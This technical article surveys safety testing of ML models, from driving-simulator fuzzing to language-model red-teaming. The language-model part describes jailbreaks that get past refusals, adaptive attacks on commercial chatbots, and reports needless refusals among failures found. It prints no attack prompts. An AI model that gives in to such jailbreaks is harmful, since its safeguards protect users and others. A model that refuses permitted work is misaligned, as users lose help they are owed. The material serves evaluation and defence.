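Suppose two models each steer a car along a straight road at 10 metres per second, making one decision per second. Model A is always wrong by 2 degrees, in a repeating pattern of right, left, left, right. Model B is always wrong by half a degree to the right. The offset is the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

| Second | A: error | A: heading | A: offset | B: error | B: heading | B: offset |
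|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2° | 2° | 0.35 m | +0.5° | 0.5° | 0.09 m |
| 2 | −2° | 0° | 0.35 m | +0.5° | 1° | 0.26 m |
| 3 | −2° | −2° | 0 m | +0.5° | 1.5° | 0.52 m |
| 4 | +2° | 0° | 0 m | +0.5° | 2° | 0.87 m |
| 8 | +2° | 0° | 0 m | +0.5° | 4° | 3.14 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. With Model B, the car therefore starts to leave the lane after four seconds, while with Model A it never strays more than 35 centimetres. On recorded data, Model A's mean squared error is 4 and Model B's is 0.25, so a developer who relied on validation loss would choose Model B.

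The table assumes that the errors stay the same wherever the car is. In practice the camera would show the lane markings shifting, and a good model would steer back. Recordings of competent drivers contain few moments when the car drifts and has to be corrected, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can steer back.

### Forty-five networks in a simulator

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early test of this problem. The researchers trained 45 networks to imitate an automatic driver in CARLA, a driving simulator. The networks chose only the steering angle, while the throttle and brake came from the automatic driver's settings. The networks learned from between 12 minutes and 80 hours of driving, and differed in depth and training method. The researchers measured each network's steering error on recorded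 drives, then had it attempt 25 trips in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather.

These are the correlations between error and the share of trips completed, ignoring the sign. A value of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none.

| Error measure | Recorded data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
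| Squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

Two of the networks had the same squared error, 0.0066, in the unfamiliar town, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other completed 56%.

The extra cameras faced 30 degrees to either side. They probably helped so much because their pictures resembled what the front camera would record if the car were pointing the wrong way. Codevilla and colleagues also tried summing the errors over successive frames, as the example above suggests, but this did no better than the plain absolute error. A recording puts the car back in the driver's position at every frame, so even a running total leaves out how the model responds to its own drift.

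Codevilla and colleagues dropped the half of the networks with the worst error before calculating the correlations. Including all the networks would probably have given higher correlations, since narrowing a range usually weakens a correlation. The figures therefore apply to choosing between fairly good models, which is the choice a developer normally faces.

### Better scores on recorded data

Many newer models plan a path several seconds ahead. The simplest open-loop score is the distance between this path and the one the human driver took. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this score penalises good paths that differ from the driver's. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds that a plan can score well even if the car's controller would struggle to follow it.

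NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, instead checks what would happen if the car followed the plan for four seconds. Its original score is

*N* × *D* × (5*T* + 2*C* + 5*E*)/12,

where *N* is for avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, *D* for staying on the drivable area, *T* for keeping a safe time gap, *C* for comfort and *E* for progress. Multiplying by *N* and *D* means that leaving the road reduces the whole score to 0, however comfortable the ride.

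The NAVSIM score predicts closed-loop driving much better than the distance from the human's path does. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight models that had both a NAVSIM score and a closed-loop score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, and they ordered only 3 of the 28 pairs of models differently. For the distance from the human's path, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 across seven models, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving. The numbers in the paper's own table give about −0.14. With only seven models, neither −0.36 nor −0.14 is distinguishable from chance.

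Other studies also find some agreement:

- Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to NAVSIM. It tests the model on artificial views from around the place the human driver reached, giving most weight to those nearest the end of the model's own plan. Across 83 planners, the result accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. These planners received the exact positions of other vehicles, so the figure may not hold for models that rely on cameras.
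- *DriveE2E* (2025) used harder and more varied recordings than usual. The model with the largest error also drove worst, but the order of two better models did not match.
- Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo, a self-driving car company, in which loss on recorded data and failures in simulation followed a regular curve within one family of models. The relationship broke down between families.

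However, a metric that correlates highly with a driving score may not predict crashes, because Bench2Drive's score also rewards finishing the route and penalises driving too slowly. Of NAVSIM's five parts, progress predicted that score best, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with only 0.45 for collision avoidance. SafeDrive had the best collision result of the models on recorded data but came fifth of eight in simulation, which Wang and colleagues attributed to its caution. *iPad* (2025) compared saved versions of a single model and found that those with better collision scores on recorded data tended to drive worse in simulation.

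A correlation between rankings also says nothing about how well the best model drives.

### Failing at turns

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a basic manoeuvre, turning at a junction. On NAVSIM's recordings, the plans of four leading models succeeded on 86% to 95% of turns. When the same models drove in closed loop, in three simulators built from real recordings, they passed 9% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the closed-loop rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88% to 100%.

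To find out why, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered junctions where a model normally succeeded. Three models then failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Each failed only when the car was rotated towards one particular side, which differed between models. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect.

They also tried the reverse, correcting each plan on failed turns by the car's heading error. These corrections, typically under 2 degrees, rescued 36 of 71 turns. Rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions rescued 3. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the two sets of rotations were equally large and differed only in direction.

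Training on the model's own mistakes helped too. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of turns in one simulator. Training it on recorded drives raised this to 51%, and further training on situations the model had driven itself into raised it to 76%.

A good score on recorded data may transfer even less well to a new place. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compared how six released models ranked on two benchmarks with how they behaved near pedestrians at a new site, and found rank correlations no stronger than 0.43.

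### Fuzzing a sequence of decisions

If failures develop over many decisions, a fuzzer has to test whole sequences. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) built *MDPFuzz* to do this. The name refers to Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe tasks in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the decision taken.

A seed in MDPFuzz is a starting situation. In CARLA, it consists of the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, including the one under test. The fuzzer changes the starting situation slightly, lets the model drive for 10 or 20 seconds, and checks for a crash. It changes nothing during the drive, because a sudden change between frames could produce a sequence that would never happen in reality.

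The oracle flags only crashes, because cars usually recover from odd decisions. When Pang and colleagues forced a car's steering fully left or right in one frame out of 100, the car never crashed in 1,000 runs. When they did this in half of the frames, it crashed in 11.5% of runs. If the forced errors went both ways, many would have cancelled out, as Model A's did.

The fuzzer keeps a start that did not cause a crash if it passes either of two tests. One is whether it lowered the model's total reward, a running score that goes up for progress and down for things like running a red light. The other is whether the drive was new. For a drive through situations *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, MDPFuzz calculates

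*p*(*s*₀) × *p*(*s*₀, *s*₁)/*p*(*s*₀) × *p*(*s*₁, *s*₂)/*p*(*s*₁) × …

The density *p* is high for situations, or pairs of successive situations, that resemble many earlier ones. MDPFuzz estimates it by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped curves to earlier drives. Each fraction measures how common it is for one situation to follow another. If *p*(*s*₀) = 0.2, *p*(*s*₀, *s*₁) = 0.04, *p*(*s*₁) = 0.1 and *p*(*s*₁, *s*₂) = 0.02, a drive of three situations scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. That is below the threshold of 0.01, so the drive counts as new. The fuzzer then updates the curves, so a similar drive would score higher.

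When choosing a seed, MDPFuzz favours starts where a tiny change makes a large difference to the reward. These are the average results of three 12-hour runs:

| Model under test | What counts as a crash | Altered starts tried | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driver trained by trial and reward | Hitting a vehicle or building | 3,477 | 162 |
| CARLA driver trained by imitation | Hitting a vehicle or building | 3,167 | 88 |
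| ACAS Xu | Aircraft colliding | 161,543 | 136 |
| Game with three cooperating agents | Agents colliding | 531,200 | 81 |
| Two-legged walker | Falling over | 6,602 | 124 |

Two hours of random starts produced only one crash for the first CARLA driver, so the search clearly helped. Pang and colleagues also reported that MDPFuzz found far fewer crashes when they switched off the novelty test and kept only the reward.

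### Does the novelty score help?

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, could not confirm that last result. They found serious bugs in the published code. In the game with cooperating agents, for example, the program stored the end of each run instead of its start, so the fuzzer often altered situations where the agents had already crashed or finished. The published code included the comparison without novelty for only one task.

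A replication study rewrote the fuzzer from its published description and added three tasks, for seven in total. Each method got 5,000 tests per task. On every task, the version without the novelty score found at least as many failures as the version with it, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu. Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks.

Every method ran the same number of tests, so the time needed to calculate novelty cannot explain the difference. That calculation also more than doubled the total time on every task except CARLA. The only result in favour of novelty was that the original code still found more crashes in CARLA with the novelty score than without it.

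The formula may be part of the problem. For a drive of 100 frames, it multiplies about 100 ratios, which tends to give a tiny or enormous number. Mazouni and colleagues saw that most scores were close to either zero or infinity, and that changing the threshold a hundredfold made little difference. Such a score can hardly separate slightly unusual drives from very unusual ones.

So the reward seems to be why MDPFuzz finds more failures than random testing. But in CARLA and the cooperative game, random testing seemed to find more varied failures, while both fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters. Mazouni and colleagues judged this from two-dimensional plots, which are a crude summary of CARLA starts that are each described by 406 numbers.

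Landing a simulated spacecraft was the one task on which fuzzing did not beat random testing. Only two numbers define each start, so Mazouni and colleagues could try 4 million evenly spaced starts, and about 0.5% of them failed. That figure gives the unsafe share for a whole sequence of decisions, which none of the fuzzing results do.

### Racing cars

Fuzzers also have to handle sequences when the software contains no learned model. In *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues built CPSFuzz, a fuzzer for systems in which software controls physical machinery. They tested it on simulated racing cars, treating the control software as a black box. CPSFuzz changes the cars' speeds during a lap, focusing on stretches of track where it has found few crashes.

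Its coverage measure depends on where the crashes happen. Each crash adds a bell-shaped curve at its position, and the score is the area under whichever curve is highest at each point. In one example, where positions range from 0 to 100, crashes at 20 and 60 give a score of nearly 2. A third crash at 25 raises the score only to about 2.6 because it is close to the crash at 20.

| Method | Tests run | Share that crashed | Coverage score |
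|---|---|---|---|
| CPSFuzz | 361 | 47% | 21.1 |
| Random | 499 | 84% | 16.3 |
| Hypothesis, which looks for rule violations | 562 | 90% | 13.5 |
| Atheris, guided by code coverage | 635 | 44% | 3.3 |

Random testing produced about 420 crashes and CPSFuzz about 170, but those from CPSFuzz were spread over more of the track. The comparison favours CPSFuzz, because it tries to raise the score being compared. But CPSFuzz also came first under an older method that groups nearby crashes, with 12 groups or isolated crashes against 8 for Hypothesis and 4 for random testing. All of Atheris's crashes were in the first 15% of the track, so code coverage seems to be a poor guide to physical behaviour as well as to neural networks.

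Unlike MDPFuzz, CPSFuzz counts only failures in new places, so it ignores an unusual drive that ends safely. That may be why its guidance helped, but Sheikhi and colleagues tested it on one task and judged success by variety, whereas Mazouni and colleagues mainly counted failures.

### Could anyone have avoided the crash?

A simulated crash shows only that one model, from one starting point, hit something in one simulator, and the same crash may not happen on a road. One of the models Gao and colleagues tested passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another, so at least one of those figures must be a poor guide to real turns. A crash may not recur even in the same simulator. CARLA randomly picks which way other vehicles go at junctions, and Mazouni and colleagues found no way to control this fully. A tester should therefore rerun a crash several times before asking a developer to fix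 it, and ideally repeat it in a second simulator or on a test track.

Some crashes are also beyond any driver's control. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. At 15 metres per second, with braking of 7.5 metres per second squared, this is 15 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent a collision. At 20 metres it can, but only if the car starts to brake within a third of a second. A computer might manage that and most people would not, so whether the crash was "avoidable" depends on whom the tester has in mind.

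Pang and colleagues test the model only from starting states in which an ideal driver would not crash. In their CARLA tests, the car begins at rest and the other vehicles do not cause collisions, so staying still would always be safe. It is therefore fair to blame the model for its crashes, but the tests leave out emergencies that other drivers create.

By contrast, HUGSIM, one of the simulators in the study of turns, has a scripted vehicle steer into the car under test in a quarter of its scenarios. When Gao and colleagues replayed the human drives in HUGSIM, the average score was 0.88 without the scripted traffic and 0.15 with it. A low score in HUGSIM is therefore weak evidence of bad driving. The replays do not show that the crashes were unavoidable, though, because a replayed car cannot brake or swerve to avoid one.

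A better check is to search for any series of decisions that avoids the crash from the same starting point. Finding one proves that the crash was avoidable in that simulator, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it was unavoidable. The racing results need this check because random speed changes caused crashes in 84% of tests, and some of those changes may have made it impossible for the cars to stay on the track.

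## Language models: testing without a formula for harm

A driving simulator detects a crash by checking whether two objects touch. No such check exists for a harmful answer from a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. The same paragraph about drug doses could help a nurse and endanger someone else, and no inequality on the words separates the two cases. Testers can still fuzz a language model, but every part of the method changes:

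| Part | Visual implant | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Picture | Prompt |
| Alteration | Blur, noise, rotation | Rewording, translation, a new setting |
| Oracle | Four formulas | Another model, or a person |
| Coverage | Range of pulses reached | Range of internal activity, or kinds of harm reached |

Path-by-path symbolic execution does not carry over to language models. One obstacle is size, since the larger Parkinson's classifier that VerQ2 analysed has about 1,500 weights and biases, while even a small chatbot has billions. The mathematics is also different. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies some of the smallest language models, which have one to four layers. Instead of ReLU, these models use a smooth curve that never switches cleanly between on and off, so their neurons have no branches to follow. Their attention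 layers, which relate the words of a prompt to each other, also multiply together numbers that each depend on the prompt. VerQ2's constraints need the output to be a weighted sum of the inputs, and this multiplication means that it no longer is.

Trying every input is also infeasible. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and these small models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. There are about 10¹¹⁷ possible prompts of 25 tokens. Even a perfect method for counting harmful inputs would need a condition that defines harm, which nobody can write down.

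### Nine false alarms in ten

Testers therefore usually have another language model, the judge, classify each answer as harmful or harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge flags all 10 but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 110 answers, roughly nine in ten of them wrongly, and harm appears to be 11 times as common as it is.

| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Apparent rate of harm |
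|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 | 9% | 0.11% |

In principle a tester can correct for this. If the judge flags a share *m* of all answers, catches a share *s* of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the true rate is

*p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

With *m* = 1.1%, *s* = 1 and *f* = 1%, the formula gives the correct result, 0.1%. But it gives 0.2% if the tester believes that *f* is 0.9%, and zero if the tester believes it is 1.1%. Estimating *f* to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 human-labelled harmless answers, nearly four times as many as the test contains.

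Having people read the 110 flagged answers is easier. This removes the false flags but does not find harmful answers that the judge missed. If the judge missed five harmful answers among the 9,895 unflagged ones, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of those at random has only a 41% chance of finding any.

The same judge can be adequate for fuzzing. If a search is effective enough that half of its 10,000 answers are harmful, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers adds only 50 false flags to 5,000 true ones. A judge's accuracy on a set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would measure harm in ordinary use.

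### Coverage for prompts

According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, coverage-guided testing assumes that reaching more of a model's behaviour makes testing more likely to reveal errors. Experiments on image classifiers had already cast doubt on this assumption when Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried the older coverage measures on four language models in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. Several measures were impractical. For example, *k*-multisection coverage requires the range of every neuron over the training data, and storing the models' internal activity for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes.

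The experiment started with 1,500 ordinary requests and added 500 prompts of another kind. In the attention layers, neuron coverage rose by an average of 3% for rewordings of the same requests, 6% for harmful requests that models are trained to refuse, and 15% for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Replacing 500 ordinary requests with jailbreaks, keeping the total the same, still raised coverage by 11%.

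The rise in coverage on jailbreaks may reflect unfamiliar text rather than harm. Jailbreaks often have an odd format, and coverage also rose in the two models without safety training, which had no refusals to bypass.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, ran what amounts to the reverse experiment, starting with harmful prompts and adding harmless ones. They also proposed a replacement for neuron coverage. Their method, RACC, runs 100 harmful prompts through the model and finds the 64 directions in which its internal activity varies most. The score of prompt *x* on direction *j* is

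*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − μ),

where *h*(*x*) is the model's internal activity, μ its average over the 100 prompts and *v*ⱼ the direction. The simplest of the six RACC measures is the share of directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. A coverage of 0.53 means that the tests reached 34 of the 64.

The table gives the average rise in coverage for three small chatbots and two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. "Neuron" is the average of five older measures.

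| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Adding harmless prompts to a safety test raised the older measures more than any other addition did. Together with Zhou and colleagues' results, this suggests that those measures rise with any prompt that differs from the ones already in the set. Plain neuron coverage hardly changed, because the starting prompts had already activated at least 99% of the neurons. Harmless prompts had little effect on RACC, but on SorryBench successful jailbreaks raised it only slightly more than other harmful prompts did.

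RACC looks for the kinds of harm represented in its 100 starting prompts, so it is weaker on other kinds. Wei and colleagues found that coverage was 25% lower for categories of harm missing from those prompts than for categories included in them. If testers haven't thought of some kind of harm, a prompt that reveals it may therefore add little to the coverage score.

### Is coverage better than choosing at random?

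Wei and colleagues also used coverage to choose tests from a pool in which half the prompts were harmless or reworded versions of others. Picking half of the batches at random should give a score of about 0.5 for useful prompts. The combined RACC measure scored 0.70 on SorryBench and 0.67 on ORBench. The older neuron-level measures scored 0.25 and 0.38, worse than chance, because they kept selecting the harmless prompts.

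In a second task, the pool held both successful and failed jailbreaks. A random order should score about 0.5. The older measures scored 0.56, and RACC scored 0.66. The gain is real but modest, and it came from sorting existing prompts, which is easier than fuzzing.

Zhou and colleagues compared coverage with random choice in a search for jailbreaks. A model reworded five seed prompts over five rounds, and after each round the search kept either the rewording that raised coverage most or a random one. By the fifth round, there were 32 successful jailbreaks with coverage and 12 with random choice. But the gap was already 6 to 2 in the first round, before coverage had been used to select any prompts, so chance or some other difference between the runs explains part of it. Zhou and colleagues call the trial preliminary, and it was limited to one model.

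Neuron activity worked better for detecting jailbreaks. A small classifier that reads the number of active neurons in each layer was right 94% of the time on average, but its false alarms would still be a problem in use. It wrongly flagged 3% to 5% of ordinary requests similar to its training data, and up to 18% of questions from another dataset. If one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary requests would make about 98% of the flags false.

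All these methods need access to a model's internal activity, which outside testers of commercial chatbots seldom have.

### Adaptive tests against fixed prompts

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, without looking inside them. A challenger model writes a test, the chatbot answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is a failure. The results influence what the challenger tries next.

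To choose among 12 categories of risk, CART mostly draws a random number for each from the distribution

Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1),

where *n* is the number of tests so far and *f* the number of failures, and picks the category with the highest draw. After ten tests without a failure, a category's draws average 0.08. After ten tests with five failures they average 0.5, the same as for a category that CART has not yet tried. The search therefore returns to known weaknesses without abandoning unexplored areas. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every category and found nothing. The 13th found a failure, and 58 of the 87 tests after the first 12 went to just two categories.

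The comparison used three families of tests: 76 cases based on published lists of AI threats, 760 from standard collections of harmful requests, and 3,254 for models that use tools such as email and files. CART used these cases as starting points, while the baseline sent them to the chatbot unchanged. CART found a higher failure rate than the baseline for every chatbot tested with both. For GLM-5.2, the rate was 15 percentage points higher on the harmful requests. The gap was widest in the tool-use tests, where the unchanged prompts found almost no failures.

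Part of this advantage comes from the fact that the two methods test different things. CART's failures include false claims and needless refusals, whereas the fixed prompts in the second family mostly ask for harmful help. Zhang and colleagues break down the average risk in that family by the ability each test exercises. Both methods tested three abilities on all seven chatbots. In 8 of the resulting 21 comparisons, the fixed prompts found more risk than CART did.

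The ranking of the chatbots changed between test families, so a developer choosing a model for an email assistant would learn little from its score on standalone prompts. Claude had the lowest risk on the threat cases and the lowest failure rate with tools, but CART raised its failure rate sharply on the harmful requests. GLM did poorly on the threat cases and with tools, but better on the harmful requests. Gemini and DeepSeek were among the most vulnerable in every family.

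### The judge steers the search

Zhang and colleagues then kept one chatbot, Kimi K2.6, as the target and tried all 49 pairings of the seven models as challenger and judge. With Gemini as judge, Kimi's failure rate was 9.7% when Claude wrote the tests and 77.0% when GPT did. With GPT writing the tests, the rate ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the judge.

When all seven judges rated the same answers to the unchanged prompts, the failure rates they reported ranged only from 0% to 5.5%, so the second range does not mean that some judges were almost three times as strict. In an adaptive run, the judge's verdicts also direct the search, so a few early differences can lead to quite different tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute 74% of the variation among the 49 results to the challenger, 6% to the judge and 21% to the particular pairing. Each pairing ran only once, so the 21% includes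 chance variation.

The failure rates stayed as far apart in longer runs. Between the 225th and 285th tests, none of the seven rates with GPT as challenger moved by more than 1.5 percentage points. A steady failure rate shows that one search has settled, and Zhang and colleagues state that none of these figures estimates how often a chatbot fails in use.

Six language models reviewed 282 of the verdicts and agreed with the original judge 98.9% of the time. However, language models may share the same blind spots, and nobody compared the verdicts with human labels. Disagreement of 1.1% matters little when a search finds dozens of failures, but in a sample where one answer in 1,000 is harmful, errors at that rate would make about nine in ten flags false.

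### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton avoid the judge by choosing an exactly defined event, in which the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. They generated random prompts of eight kinds, such as strings of English words or pieces of computer code, and picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran the model 4.3 billion times. A one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many runs, so the estimates for the rarest events are typically off by about half.

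Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw prompts from a distribution *q* that makes the event more likely, and count each success as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is the original distribution. Suppose only one prompt triggers the event, and it appears once in a million draws from *p* but once in ten from *q*. Each success then counts as 0.00001, so 1,000 successes in 10,000 draws average out to one in a million, the correct probability. One method adjusts the odds of each token separately. The other changes a prompt one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

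Importance sampling has to find a trigger, which is sometimes practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the probability of each code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

Their third method needs no trigger. It splits the model's internal activity into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different prompts. Say the event occurs when the parts add up to at least 10, and three prompts give these values:

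| | First part | Second part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Prompt 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

None of the three prompts triggers the event. But pairing each first part with each second part gives nine combinations, and one of them reaches 10 (5 from the first part of Prompt 3 plus 5 from the second part of Prompt 2), so the estimate is 1/9. With 65,536 prompts, the same method gives 4.3 billion pairs. The estimate is right only if the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. If a second part of 5 occurs only with a first part of 3, for example, the true probability is zero.

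Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* by

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. Importance sampling did best, followed by recombination. A fourth method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, barely beat guessing the same number every time.

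That ranking depended on a correction, which Wu and Hilton made because the methods often returned zero. They adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could compare the raw estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Recombination never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

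Parulekar and Liu's own method splits one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many points that resemble the model's internal activity and keeps those that pass a threshold for how close they come to producing the target token. It then makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the points pass each of seven thresholds, the estimate is 10⁻⁷. These estimates were closer to the truth on average, but varied more from token to token. The method also assumes a distribution for the internal activity, and where that assumption was wrong, it sometimes gave a probability that was much too low.

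The new method beat recombination on two of the three models and tied on the third when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is safer in a safety test, but this tendency does not make recombination's estimates sound upper bounds.

A single token is also much simpler than a harmful answer. Parulekar and Liu describe two methods for complete answers. Angell and colleagues (2026) sample from a copy of the model altered to misbehave more often, then reweight the results, while Dorman and colleagues (2026) search directly among possible answers. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a complex event, such as writing faulty code, by using another model to judge whether it occurred. The estimate then depends on a judge again. If the judge wrongly flags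 one harmless answer in 1,000, even a perfect estimator will give a rate of about one in 1,000 for an event that never happens.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast the risk in a large deployment. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that any one response to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than a pass or a fail, because two queries that have produced only safe answers so far may have very different chances of producing an unsafe one, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion.

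The forecast uses the largest of these probabilities. Extreme-value theory describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with the size of the sample. Engineers also use it to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. In a simplified example, the riskiest query in a typical group of 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10 million, and in a group of 1,000, one in a million. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million queries would produce the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 safe answers, the rule of three could only put an upper limit of 0.3% on the average rate.

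The trend may not continue. Jones and colleagues list several remaining checks, including whether each set of queries fits the assumed curve and how uncertain each forecast is. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, which is reasonable for routine use but doubtful once people look for ways around a model's refusals. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the largest elicitation probability during deployment, so that a developer can update the forecast as queries change and see the risk rising before the behaviour appears.

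## What test results say about risk

Forecasting the riskiest query from a small sample is one of the few methods in the seven cases that estimate what will happen in use. Most of the others count the failures a search found or measure the unsafe share of a region the tester chose. The table compares the main tools in each case.

| Case | Oracle | Access to the model's internals | Quantity obtained | Guarantee | Largest model handled |
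|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Same class after an alteration | Neuron outputs | Faulty pictures found | None about the rest | ImageNet classifiers |
| Traffic signs | Same class, unless another label is near | None | Faults and wrong pairs found | None about the rest | ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier |
| Visual implants | Four formulas | None | Violations found and their variety | None about the rest | Encoder for 225 electrodes |
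| Medical classifiers | Same class as a known input | All weights | Misclassified inputs in a region | Exact count or proven bound | 70 hidden neurons |
| Aircraft | Inequality on the scores | All weights | Probability of a violation | Proven bounds for an assumed distribution, apart from rounding | 10,000 neurons, but few inputs |
| Driving | Crash in a simulator | None | Crashing starts found | None about the rest | Complete driving models |
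| Language models | Another model, or one exact token | None, or internal activity | Failures found, or probability of a token | None, or statistical | Commercial chatbots; for token probabilities, models of one to four layers |

The tools that can prove something about a network work only if it is small or has few inputs. Chatbots and large image classifiers have to be tested with other tools, which prove nothing about the failures they missed. A good oracle doesn't remove this limit. The visual implants have the clearest oracle of the seven, but their encoders take whole pictures as input, which are far too large for the counting tools.

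### Four gaps between a score and a risk

Risk is the probability of a harm together with its severity. For an ML component, take *P*(*x*) from the operational profile, and write *H*(*x*) for the chance that the component's output on *x* leads to harm and *S*(*x*) for how severe that harm would be. The expected harm per input is then

Σ *P*(*x*) *H*(*x*) *S*(*x*),

with the sum running over all inputs. Safety engineers often list severe and minor harms separately instead of adding them up, because in a single total a fall in minor injuries can offset a rise in deaths.

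Accuracy and robustness can differ from this sum in four ways. An average can hide rare failures, such as the impossible pulses that the retinal encoder produced during fuzzing but not on 10,000 ordinary pictures.

A robustness score also weights every input in a region equally, regardless of *P*(*x*). For example, the 2.20% violation rate of one aircraft network counts an intruder behind the aircraft as heavily as one ahead.

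Errors also differ in severity. For the traffic signs, MuL2's fault coverage gives confusing two parking signs the same weight as missing a stop sign. Dong and colleagues give the example of traffic lights, where reading red as green is a safety failure but reading green as red only affects performance.

Finally, the surrounding system can raise or lower *H*(*x*). A repeated steering error of half a degree can accumulate until the car leaves its lane, while an implant's firmware can block an unsafe pulse before it reaches the patient.

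### From a wrong label to a collision

Dong and colleagues use two standard safety engineering methods to find out how an error affects a system. Their example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. In one method, a hazard and operability study, a group of experts goes through each flow of data in the system and considers what would happen if it were, say, "too late" or had the "wrong value". A wrong value from the vehicle's object detector could make the vehicle navigate erratically and then collide with the equipment.

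A fault tree connects these events with logic gates. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur together. Suppose the detector mislabels a pipe on one approach in 1,000, and an acoustic guidance system that should prevent the collision fails on one approach in 100. If a collision requires both failures and they are independent, it happens on one approach in 100,000. The same calculation gives the detector error rate needed to meet a collision target. If the target is at most one collision per million approaches and the acoustic system stays the same, the detector can mislabel a pipe on at most one approach in 10,000.

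If the camera and the acoustic system don't fail independently, for example because the same cloud of bubbles can disturb both, the collision rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

Someone also has to decide what collision rate is acceptable. Dong and colleagues list several principles for this, including a British one that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable and a French one that a new railway system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They suggest judging the underwater vehicle against human divers and remote operators, but warn there may be too little data on how well people do the job.

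### When a search finds nothing

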